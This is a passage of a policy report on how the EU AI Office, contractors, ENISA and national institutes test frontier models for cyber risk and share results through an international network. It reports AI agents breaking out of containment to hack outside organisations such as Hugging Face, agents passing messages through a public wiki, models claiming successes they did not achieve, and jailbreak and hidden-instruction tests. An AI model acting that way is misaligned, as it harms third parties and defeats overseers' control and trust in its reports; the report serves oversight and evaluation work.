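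Capgemini and Wavestone should know a lot about how large companies defend their networks, which AISI's ranges have so far represented poorly. But there is less public evidence of how well they test frontier models than there is for AISI. LNE may help with this, since the consortium lists AI evaluation among LNE's skills.

Independence could be a problem here too. Capgemini sells AI services to businesses, so it may have contracts with the companies whose models it will test. When the Commission appoints an independent expert, the implementing regulation requires it to consider the expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts do not automatically disqualify the expert. The provider can object to the choice but cannot veto it.

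### When a model gets much better at hacking

If an American provider is about to release its first model that can take over a well-defended network, the company will learn this before anyone else, from its own tests. Its external evaluator should find out next if the company has signed the Code. American agencies may also know if the company took part in their voluntary review.

The AI Office knows the model exists because the provider had to notify the Commission. It learns about the jump when the Model Report arrives, or earlier if the provider chooses to mention it. In the report, the provider might say that the model is dangerous without safeguards but that its filters make it safe enough to sell.

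The Office then has to decide whether to believe this. It can ask for the transcripts of the safeguard tests, or consult the Board and order its own test. For that, it could ask the Capgemini consortium to run its private cyber tests and try to get past the filters. The provider would have to give the testers suitable access by a set deadline.

If the testers find an easy jailbreak, the Commission can require stronger filters or limit the model to vetted users. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it and take the model off the EU market. If the testers can't get past the filters, the Commission has much less reason to intervene, however capable the model is without them.

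The Commission could easily take weeks to consult the Board, arrange access and run a good test, and the model may be on sale throughout. Emergency measures are faster but require an apparent breach of the Act. An order also covers only the EU market, so, like a British ban, it would not stop criminals elsewhere. If the provider never offered the model in the EU, the AI Office would have little power over it.

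### The first enforcement questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got its powers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies protect against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of released models.

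OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first companies to receive requests. The requests went mainly to companies not already in informal talks with the Office, and in September the Commission would not say whether either company had received one.

The Commission's tone hardened as more incidents came to light. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Four days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. According to Cornelißen, the date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly.

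On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

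The Commission has since confirmed the requests, which included questions from the Scientific Panel. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A request for information does not establish that a company has broken the law, and by late November the Commission had announced no fines or orders over the incidents.

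The regulator may not have jurisdiction over the laboratory incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the incidents. The exemption is meant to let companies experiment without filling in forms for every prototype. If it does apply here, the Act does not cover some of the most serious incidents that frontier models have caused so far.

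The Commission may be able to act despite the exemption. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind rather than escapes. It also ends when a model goes on the market. The models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month, so whether the exemption applied could depend on the exact dates. Even if the escape is exempt, the Commission can still ask what it showed about the risks of a model OpenAI now sells.

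The cases also tested the duty to report incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack under the Act. If the exemption applied, however, a company might have no duty to report such an attack.

### The case for joining testing to legal power

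The best argument for the European arrangement is that access does not depend on a company's goodwill. When AISI lost access to new American models in September, it could only wait. Once a model is on the EU market, the AI Office can insist on access, and a company under pressure from Washington can answer that European law requires it to comply. The Office's claim to access is weaker before release, when a cyber test is most useful, but a company that plans to sell in Europe knows that the Office may test its model.

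Unlike AISI, the Office can also act on what it finds. If its testers found an easy jailbreak, the Commission could require the provider to fix it. This power may help even when nobody uses it, because it gives providers a reason to fix such problems before the Office tests their models.

A regulator also needs tests to enforce the rules it already has. Providers must answer truthfully about how dangerous their models are, but the threat of a fine will deter misleading answers only if someone can find out that an answer is false. This would be difficult for a regulator that only reads documents.

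The arrangement also protects companies. When the Commission demands access, it must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline, and a company can challenge its decisions in court.

### About forty people

The most serious objection is that the AI Office does not have enough people to use these powers. The responsible unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late September, the *New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40 (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). AISI has more than twice as many technical staff and no laws to enforce. The European unit also covers biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so only some of its roughly 40 staff can be working on cyber risk.

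Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The article predicts that until the team grows, the Office will mostly act on complaints instead of checking providers systematically. Relying on complaints would be a poor way to deal with cyber risk, because the first people to notice a dangerous model might be its victims.

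Some of the criticism comes from the Commission's allies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify these declarations, including companies' evaluation results.

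The Commission replies that the law is sound and in use. On 9 October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), and Regnier had already said that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper". Neither statement addresses complaints about staffing, but the Commission's actions are a better answer. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, set up the Scientific Panel and hired the contractors, and it plans a separate evaluation capacity for 2027.

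Contracting out testing is reasonable, since the Office could hardly hire specialists in every risk at once, but it still needs staff who can judge the work. If a contractor reports that a model failed to break into a network, someone at the Office must be able to tell whether the contractor tried hard enough. That person may later have to defend the result against a provider whose engineers know the model much better.

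The European Commission partly concedes the point in its July action plan, which says that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU and that Europe urgently needs some of this expertise. As of late November, the only enforcement steps the Commission had made public under the new powers were requests for information. The signatories of the open letter were still urging it to move on to evaluating models.

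## The planned EU evaluation capacity and ENISA's testing platform

The European Commission's action plan of 7 July 2026 sets out how the Commission hopes to get more model testers in Europe. The plan is a communication, a document in which the Commission announces what it intends to do. It puts no duties on companies and gives the AI Office no new powers.

Two of its projects are easy to confuse because both involve testing AI models for cybersecurity. The EU evaluation capacity would measure how dangerous models are and whether their safeguards work. The secure testing platform would let organisations such as banks and hospitals test how well a model can defend a network.

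A hospital might therefore try a model on the platform and recommend buying it, while the evaluation capacity reports that the model's safeguards are easy to bypass.

| | Evaluation capacity | Testing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess models' risks and providers' safeguards | Try out AI on defensive work |
| Users | Providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office | Operators of critical infrastructure, and public authorities |
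| Operator | Not yet chosen | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service |
| Legal effect | Cannot certify a model, but its reports can reach the AI Office | None, because it does not judge compliance with the AI Act |
| Planned date | 2027 | End of 2026 |

### What the evaluation capacity would do

The plan leaves open whether the "capacity" would be a new institute, a group of existing ones or a contract with a company. The European Commission intends to launch a call, the EU's usual way of inviting organisations to apply for funding. The capacity must cover cybersecurity and could also cover other dangers, such as the misuse of biotechnology. It is supposed to build on existing expertise in the member states.

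Providers would be among the evaluation capacity's main customers. Those that have signed the Code of Practice normally need an outside evaluator for a model with systemic risk, and the capacity would give them a European option. A company might ask it to measure how well an unreleased model attacks networks, and the company could then repair any safeguards that failed.

An evaluator in this position should have extensive access to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which summarises the Code, signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access. This can include the model's written reasoning, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

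The evaluator's report goes to the AI Office with the Model Report, so the regulator would get independent evidence about a model without ordering a test itself.

The Commission also wants the capacity to produce "early warning signals" when it finds a risk, but the plan does not specify who would receive them or how soon. If they went to the AI Office, the regulator could learn about a dangerous hacking ability before the Model Report arrived. A provider that feared this might hire a different tester. If the warnings went only to the provider, companies would be more willing to use the capacity, but the AI Office would learn about the risk no sooner than it does when a provider uses a private tester.

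### Why it will not certify models

According to a footnote in the plan, the capacity will not be a "conformity assessment body". In EU product law, this is an organisation that tests, inspects or certifies products to check whether they meet legal requirements. For example, a company needs a certificate from one of these bodies before it can sell a pacemaker in the EU. Under the AI Act, these bodies also assess some products that contain AI. The Act has no conformity assessment procedure for general-purpose models, so the capacity would have no certificate to grant.

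The capacity's test results would therefore neither make a model legal nor keep it off the market. Suppose the capacity's evaluators cannot get past a model's filters, but a month later the AI Office's own testers find an easy jailbreak. The provider could not claim that anyone had already approved the model, but it could argue that it had been careful enough to hire a competent evaluator, which might help it when the Commission decides on a fine.

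This seems right for cyber tests, because a certificate would imply more assurance than the tests can provide. A certificate based on AISI's first test of Mythos Preview would have become misleading as soon as a newer version with the same name completed the Cooling Tower range.

The capacity will, however, have less influence than a certifier, which can tell a company to fix a fault or stay off the market. The capacity can only report the fault and leave the response to the provider and the AI Office. It would resemble AISI in this respect, except that a regulator with the power to act would read its reports.

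### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

The Commission also promised criteria for the third-party evaluators that providers hire under the Code. The AI Office discussed the criteria at its July workshop but has not announced a final version.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the invitation to that workshop, excluded from the discussion the Scientific Panel and the independent experts whom the Commission itself appoints to test a model. Separate rules apply to them. The evaluation capacity might therefore have to follow one set of rules when a provider hires it and another when the Commission does.

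A company might pay the capacity to test its model, and a few months later the AI Office might want the capacity's help in investigating the same company. The Commission has to consider an expert's recent contracts with providers, so the AI Office may find the capacity harder to use as it attracts more customers. Public funding would make the capacity less dependent on fees, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

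While experts were still drafting the Code, the think tank interface had asked for more, including that the AI Office accredit evaluators so that providers would trust them with sensitive information. It also wanted outside assessment to be the default, with exemptions only for providers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It argued that new testing organisations need some certainty about demand before they enter the market. Accreditation would approve the tester rather than the model, so it could coexist with the Commission's decision not to certify models.

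### A practice ground for defenders

ENISA and the JRC are building the platform for people who have networks to protect. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists finance, energy, health, transport and public administration among the sectors the platform will serve. Participants will try AI on tasks such as finding and repairing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. They will use cyber ranges so that they can see how AI agents behave without risking live systems, such as the computers that run a power station.

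To save time, the Commission would rather adapt existing ranges than build new ones, and it may upgrade a platform that the JRC already manages. Companies can contribute their own ranges and may get summaries of the test results in return.

Participants will bring their own access keys (the codes that let a customer use a provider's model) and pay their own costs, as the platform will not supply the models. This should make the platform cheaper to run, but a hospital without access to the strongest models will not be able to test them there.

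Participants will also use their own tools and remain responsible for their own methods, while ENISA combines the results. Combining them will be difficult because results depend so much on elicitation. If a bank gives a model ten times the token budget that a water company does, the two may reach opposite conclusions about the same product. ENISA would at least need to know each participant's model version, tools and token budget to give useful advice to everyone else.

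Containment will be another problem. The strongest closed models usually run on their providers' computers, so the platform will need some connection to the outside world. ENISA and the JRC will have to ensure that agents cannot use this connection to leave the mock network. Three weeks after the Commission published its plan, AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had acted against real organisations.

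### The blueprint for access

The organisations that need to defend themselves often can't get the best models, and the Commission complains that providers rarely explain how they decide who gets access. In response, the Commission and ENISA are writing a European Blueprint for structured access.

The blueprint would set out criteria for different kinds of applicants, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. It would also set security conditions to keep models from reaching criminals through careless users, and create a mechanism to speed up access for those who qualify. The mechanism should also encourage providers to tell European organisations early about planned access programmes. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen presented the blueprint as help for providers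 too, who have to decide whom to trust and on what terms.

Providers will be free to ignore the blueprint, but they have some reason to use it, because the Code lists releasing a model in stages as an example of a safety measure. A company that followed the blueprint could present this to the AI Office as part of its effort to reduce risk. The company would also have less work to do checking whether an unfamiliar organisation, such as a power company in Slovenia, is genuine and secure.

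The Commission also wants the blueprint to explain what the EU should do if a provider or a foreign government cuts off access to an AI model. This was a realistic worry in July because the US government had barred non-citizens from two Anthropic models weeks earlier. A contingency plan could help a hospital switch quickly to another model, but it could not restore access to the original.

The Commission and the member states may also buy access jointly. A joint purchase might get small countries better terms from a provider, but it would not protect them from an American export restriction.

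### What has appeared so far

The Commission's documents are unclear about when the evaluation capacity will start work. In its press release, the Commission expects the capacity to be operational in 2027, but a factsheet (European Commission, 2026) appears to give 2027 as the date for launching the call. That would leave little time to choose a winner, hire staff and build tests in the same year.

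Another EU call gives applicants four and a half months to submit proposals. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre's *New ECCC call for proposals under the Digital Europe Programme* (2026) announced up to €96 million for cybersecurity projects on 1 September 2026, with a deadline of 14 January 2027. If the evaluation call opened next spring on a similar schedule, the capacity might well not test its first model until 2028.

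The September call funds seven topics, including AI tools for detecting threats, security for small businesses and the protection of undersea cables, but not the evaluation capacity. The Commission does not appear to have opened the separate call for the capacity, or announced a budget or who may apply.

Participants in the September call must meet EU security requirements. If these are strict, they could exclude foreign testers from the evaluation capacity. That would keep sensitive results under European control, but it would also exclude many of the most experienced people. Letting a British or American evaluator open a European branch would probably produce good tests sooner, though the EU would still depend partly on an organisation based elsewhere.

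The Commission promised the platform and the blueprint by the end of 2026. In early October, ENISA and the JRC were still building the platform, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early December, the Commission had apparently not opened the platform or published the blueprint.

### European tests of Chinese models

In October, three EU officials confirmed to *Politico* that ENISA and the JRC were already testing open-weight models from China, without waiting for the platform. Neither body had spoken about this work before.

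The JRC's tests of Chinese models are part of a study that also covers leading American and European ones. A Commission spokesman said the study examines the models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The JRC runs the models on its own secure computers and did not ask the Chinese developers for special access. The Commission has no plans to use the models in its daily work.

ENISA is testing "a couple" of Chinese models, according to Stanciuc. It also has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. ENISA can download an open-weight model the day it comes out, but its efforts to get Anthropic's Mythos lasted from spring until September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

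The tests are useful for defence as well as for judging threats. The Commission's plan encourages organisations to look for flaws in their systems with models that are already available, particularly open-source ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and both defenders and criminals can download them. A European power company might like a model that no foreign government can switch off, but it would first want to know whether the model is reliable and safe to use.

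However, a second Commission official told *Politico* that safety and security are not the main focus of the JRC's tests. They are therefore not equivalent to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which measured the model's ability to build exploits and tested whether its safeguards could be bypassed. The planned evaluation capacity could do similar work if it also tests open-weight models, but the plan describes its work mainly as a service to providers. A Chinese developer is unlikely to hire it, so someone else would have to pay for those tests.

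### The case for a European evaluator

Most of the leading evaluators are outside the EU, so the Commission can read what they publish but has no right to see their unpublished findings. Britain's AISI reports to British ministers, and private evaluators owe their clients confidentiality. A European evaluator would give the EU staff who have run tests themselves and can tell when someone else's test is too easy.

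The AI Office needs such people because less than a third of its staff were working on AI safety in June, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Capgemini consortium can run cyber tests for the Office, but that arrangement does not give providers a European tester to hire.

Timing may be a stronger argument for the capacity than geography. A provider that hires an evaluator gives it access before release, when the AI Office's legal claim to the model is weakest. The capacity could therefore let European testers examine an unreleased model without a legal dispute over whether the Commission may see it.

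It would also make it harder for providers to use the Code's exemption for those that cannot find a suitable evaluator, since a well-known cyber evaluator would be working in the EU. They might still qualify if that evaluator was fully booked.

But a provider with several qualified evaluators available would have no duty to pick the European one. American companies already work with testers they know, and the White House could ask them to withhold an unreleased model from the EU's evaluator, as it reportedly did with AISI. A European evaluator would add to the EU's expertise but would not by itself secure access to more models.

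### Recommendations and one more body

Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations and noted that the EU was relying on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos. Le Monde Informatique's *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité* called the plan timid, a statement of intentions that could not constrain the mostly American models.

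The criticism is fair to the blueprint, which providers can ignore, but less fair to the plan as a whole, because the Commission already had a law that allowed fines and was about to gain the power to enforce it. It lacked people who could test models, and it can pay for them without passing another law. A recommendation that providers hire good evaluators is also more useful if the regulator can punish providers for misleading answers about the results. But none of this helps if the evaluators don't get enough money to do the work.

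The EU also already has many bodies involved in testing. The AI Office has its own staff, contractors and the Scientific Panel, and the AI Act also provides for testing support structures. The Office can run cyber tests itself. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Office and two other members of an international network ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in a joint exercise. A sceptic could reasonably ask why the Commission does not hire more people at the Office, instead of adding another employer to compete for a small number of experts.

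The best argument for a separate evaluator is that a provider can't sensibly hire the AI Office to check its model before release. The AI Office would be advising on safeguards that it might later have to penalise the provider for, and the provider would have a reason to hide its worst results. A separate evaluator can do these checks and keep doing them after a particular contract ends.

That justifies having the capacity, but not necessarily funding it first. If money is short, hiring more technical staff at the AI Office may be a better use of it, because someone there will have to judge the evaluation results.

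## Testing bodies in other countries and the network that joins them

Few governments could staff a body like AISI, even with the money, because few people know how to test a frontier model for cyber risk. A cheaper plan is to use specialists who already work in the country's cybersecurity agency or universities, and to share the rest of the work with other countries.

Australia's experience suggests that a country can contribute to international testing before it has an AI safety institute. Its researchers ran cyber tests on AI agents for an international exercise in July 2025, several months before the government announced one. Countries also don't all have to repeat every test, because a model that can take over the Zero Energy network in London could do the same in Canberra. A smaller country mainly needs people who can tell whether such a result is sound and what it means for its hospitals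 and power companies.

How well existing bodies can test AI models for cyber risk depends on which organizations host them, how much of their work concerns cyber risk, how they get access to models, and whether a regulator uses their findings.

### France combines four existing bodies

France opened INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. Its researchers and engineers belong to four older organisations:

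- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the public research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the measurement laboratory that has since joined the Commission's cyber consortium;
- PEReN, a government team of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms.

Two government offices steer INESIA's work, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. One is the secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister and includes ANSSI. The other is the economy ministry's directorate for business, so INESIA answers to officials who want French companies to adopt AI as well as those who worry about attacks.

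When INESIA opened, LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in language processing, image processing and robotics (LNE, 2025). LNE therefore has a lot of practice in measurement, though mostly on much simpler questions than whether an agent can take over a network. ANSSI knows more than LNE about how real attacks unfold.

On 7 December 2026, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) describes how the testers gave models the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet) and a replica of a road tunnel. Models took control of the tunnel's fans, but they still reported successes they had not achieved.

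The tunnel test matters because most published cyber tests concern office networks, and Mythos Preview's first attempts at AISI's industrial range never got past the office computers. The test used a replica, with no operators who might notice the fans behaving strangely, so it doesn't show that a model could do this to a working tunnel. A tester who believed the models' false claims would score the models too highly, and a maintainer would waste time on flaws that don't exist, as happened on a small scale with curl.

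INESIA has no legal power over providers, and little is public about whether it gets models before release. ANSSI says its work supports the application of the EU AI Act, but the AI Office decides what to do about a dangerous model. For 2027, INESIA plans to develop France's own skills in attacking models, follow up on incidents, and work more closely with other countries' institutes.

France also hopes to gain influence this way. According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), France is far behind the United States and China in building models and is promoting its expertise in AI security instead.

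The weak point of the French arrangement is that it relies on ANSSI engineers who already had other work. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported in August that the agency was in heavy demand to assess systems that use AI. It also reported that ANSSI was looking for a contractor to give a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, which is good practice. But combining agencies adds no experts, and the people who test models may be the same people the government needs during an attack.

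### Germany relies on its cybersecurity agency

Germany has gone further in avoiding a new institute. Its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, belongs to the interior ministry. It protects federal networks, certifies IT products and supervises many companies under cybersecurity law. It also advises on the risks of language models, sometimes with ANSSI, as in their 2024 publication on AI coding assistants.

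The BSI is better known for this sort of advice than for measuring what frontier models can do. It can test open-weight models and buy access to commercial ones, but it has no publicly known arrangement for routine testing before release. The government chose the Federal Network Agency, not the BSI, as its main authority for the AI Act, and the AI Office supervises the most capable models rather than any national authority.

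This division of labour is reasonable if the AI Office can do its part. But its safety unit is small, so the office may need expertise from agencies like the BSI as much as they rely on the office.

### Institutes in Asia and Canada

Japan put its AI safety institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on computer security. The institute published a guide to finding weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, and in October 2025 it signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on evaluation. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, so a worrying test result would lead to advice or persuasion.

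South Korea's institute is part of ETRI, a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Its legal basis is firmer than AISI's because the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for the science minister to run such an institute. The Act also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce the models' risks. The ministry enforces this requirement, and the institute supplies expertise.

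The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. That fine is too small to matter much to a leading developer, whereas the EU can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act probably does more to protect the Korean institute from shifts in political support than to get it access to unreleased models.

Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and works closely with the government's digital regulator. The country has no general AI law, and a separate agency handles national cybersecurity. Singapore has more experience running joint tests than the others in this group, partly because it has its own testing platform, Moonshot.

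Canada launched its institute in November 2024 within the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which defends government networks, is part of the country's signals intelligence agency. A bill that would have created duties for AI developers lapsed in January 2025, which left the institute with no AI regulator to advise.

### China tests before release, but mostly for content

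Unlike the AI Office, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has a power much like licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator before offering the Chinese public an AI service that can influence public opinion. Officials can test the service themselves and delay its launch.

The tests mainly check what a model says. A technical standard issued in 2024 requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The risks the standard lists include threats to the political order, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could meet these requirements without anyone checking whether it can build an exploit.

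Chinese researchers test models for cyber risk outside the regulator's filing process. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and found that none had crossed even its warning threshold, though models have improved much since then. China has also set up an association of universities and research institutes as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The association is not the regulator, and a bad result on a cyber test does not automatically delay a model's filing.

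China therefore has a regulator with plenty of power over releases, but its public test mostly covers subjects other than cyber risk. Foreign governments would learn little about the hacking ability of a model like GLM-5.2 from its filing, so they have to measure it themselves.

### A network with ten members

Testing bodies that share their work do so mainly through a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI represents the United Kingdom, CAISI represents the United States, and the AI Office represents the EU. France is a member in its own right and is also represented through the EU, while Germany is represented only through the EU. China is not a member.

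In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names that year, which probably made the network's old name awkward.

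The new aim is also narrower. Governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how many times to repeat a test.

At a meeting in Seoul in mid-2026 the network presented its first guidance on best practice, written for third-party evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, improving elicitation and keeping proper records. Members have also published their own advice. INESIA, for example, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power or expertise to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then to run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

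The network has published results from three joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The second, in February 2025, covered ten languages and included a cyber part led by Britain. France contributed its own cyber benchmark, and Japan and South Korea translated cyber tests into their languages.

### The joint test of AI agents

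The third exercise, in July 2025, was the first to focus on agents. Its main purpose was to learn how to test agents well, and comparing models was secondary (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The report does not name the models used.

In the cyber part, AISI, the AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, "Model E" and "Model F", on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. Each model got ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams first ran the tests with the same settings to check that their set-ups matched. Each team then changed one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the token limit.

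Most of the changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate, and Model F succeeded in only about 8% of its Cybench attempts. When testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the models often started Python from the command line instead. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, made Model E worse but hardly affected Model F. (The report's closing list of findings has the two models the wrong way round.)

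Doubling the token limit to five million produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The report warns that this may not hold for stronger models. It did not hold for Mythos Preview, which less than a year later was still making progress on AISI's ranges at far higher limits.

The most useful finding is probably that faulty tests caused some of the models' failures. A search of the transcripts found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a service that didn't respond, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. At the time, such errors mostly made models look weaker than they were, but by the summer of 2026 they had also become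 a safety problem.

Singapore led the other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information. For this part, the institutes translated 156 tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The larger of two other models behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller in about 23%. Each model had only one run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

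Some tests gave an agent an ordinary request that led it to material containing hidden malicious instructions. Canada's analysts found that the models appeared safer in Farsi than in English on these tests only because they were worse at using the tools needed to carry out the instructions. The analysts expect this apparent safety to disappear as the models' Farsi improves.

Two other language models acted as automatic judges and disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on such a judge in one of these languages could get a badly misleading result, and might not discover the error without native speakers to check it.

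### What countries gain by sharing the work

The exercise shows why a small institute would want partners. Running 119 cyber tasks ten times on each of the two models took 2,380 attempts, before anyone changed a setting. The transcripts then needed analysis, which Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with. Seah and colleagues say that dividing up the analysis made better use of the institutes' staff. The teams also used a version of Cybench that CAISI had prepared, though the United States did not take part in the exercise.

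Comparable results are arguably an even better reason to cooperate. If two countries test with the same settings and still disagree, they can tell whether the disagreement is about the model or the test. Shared settings would also help a regulator, because a provider would find it harder to dismiss a result that several countries had obtained by the same method.

Joint work is slow, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercise after July 2025. If cyber time horizons have kept growing at the pace AISI last estimated, they are now about twelve times as long as they were that month. The methods from the earlier exercises may still be useful, but the scores are almost no help in judging current models.

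### Who runs the tests and who may see the results

A country that takes part in a joint test may not be able to run the test alone. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of all ten members' roles in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and Britain did so in all three, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs.

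Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. Its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues conclude that more resources on the same terms would not make a country like Kenya independent. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

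This record is limited as evidence. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and Canada, a rich country, may have preferred to concentrate on analysis. The cyber part of the third exercise also used open-weight models, which any member could have downloaded without a company's permission. The members that did not run them there more likely lacked computers or staff, had other work under the network's division of tasks, or chose not to.

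Secrecy is harder to fix, because ten governments are unlikely to trust one another equally with, for example, a working method for breaking into a power company. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they test models, but should withhold sensitive cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. That is sensible, but these are some of the materials a small institute would find most useful.

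Security agencies also have smaller groups for sharing sensitive findings, such as the Five Eyes, which issued a joint warning in June 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*, reported that the group called for a response from the whole of society. The warning was public advice, and it is not known how many test results the agencies exchange in private. If they share the most sensitive findings within the Five Eyes, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya would not receive them there, although all five belong to the network.

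Members of the network also have competing national interests. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. Other members presumably promote their own interests too, but most of the companies whose models they want to test are based in the United States. Britain lost access in September even though it coordinated the network.

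So a country can save a lot of effort by sharing methods and testing open-weight models with others. But for access to an unreleased model, it still depends on the provider, an ally, or its own laws, because it can't rely on the network for this.

### How the bodies compare

The column on access combines the published record of the joint exercises with what is known about national arrangements.

| Body | Host | Cyber remit | Access to models | Link to a regulator |
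|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: INESIA | Four existing bodies, steered by the security secretariat and the economy ministry | Tests models' ability to attack; ANSSI also defends networks | Ran its own tests in one joint exercise; little is public about early access | Supports the application of the EU AI Act |
| Germany: BSI | Interior ministry | Defence, certification and advice | No publicly known routine access before release | Supervises cybersecurity; other bodies lead on the AI Act |
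| Japan: AI safety institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Guidance; translated cyber tests | Ran its own tests in one exercise; agreement with Anthropic | AI law has no penalties |
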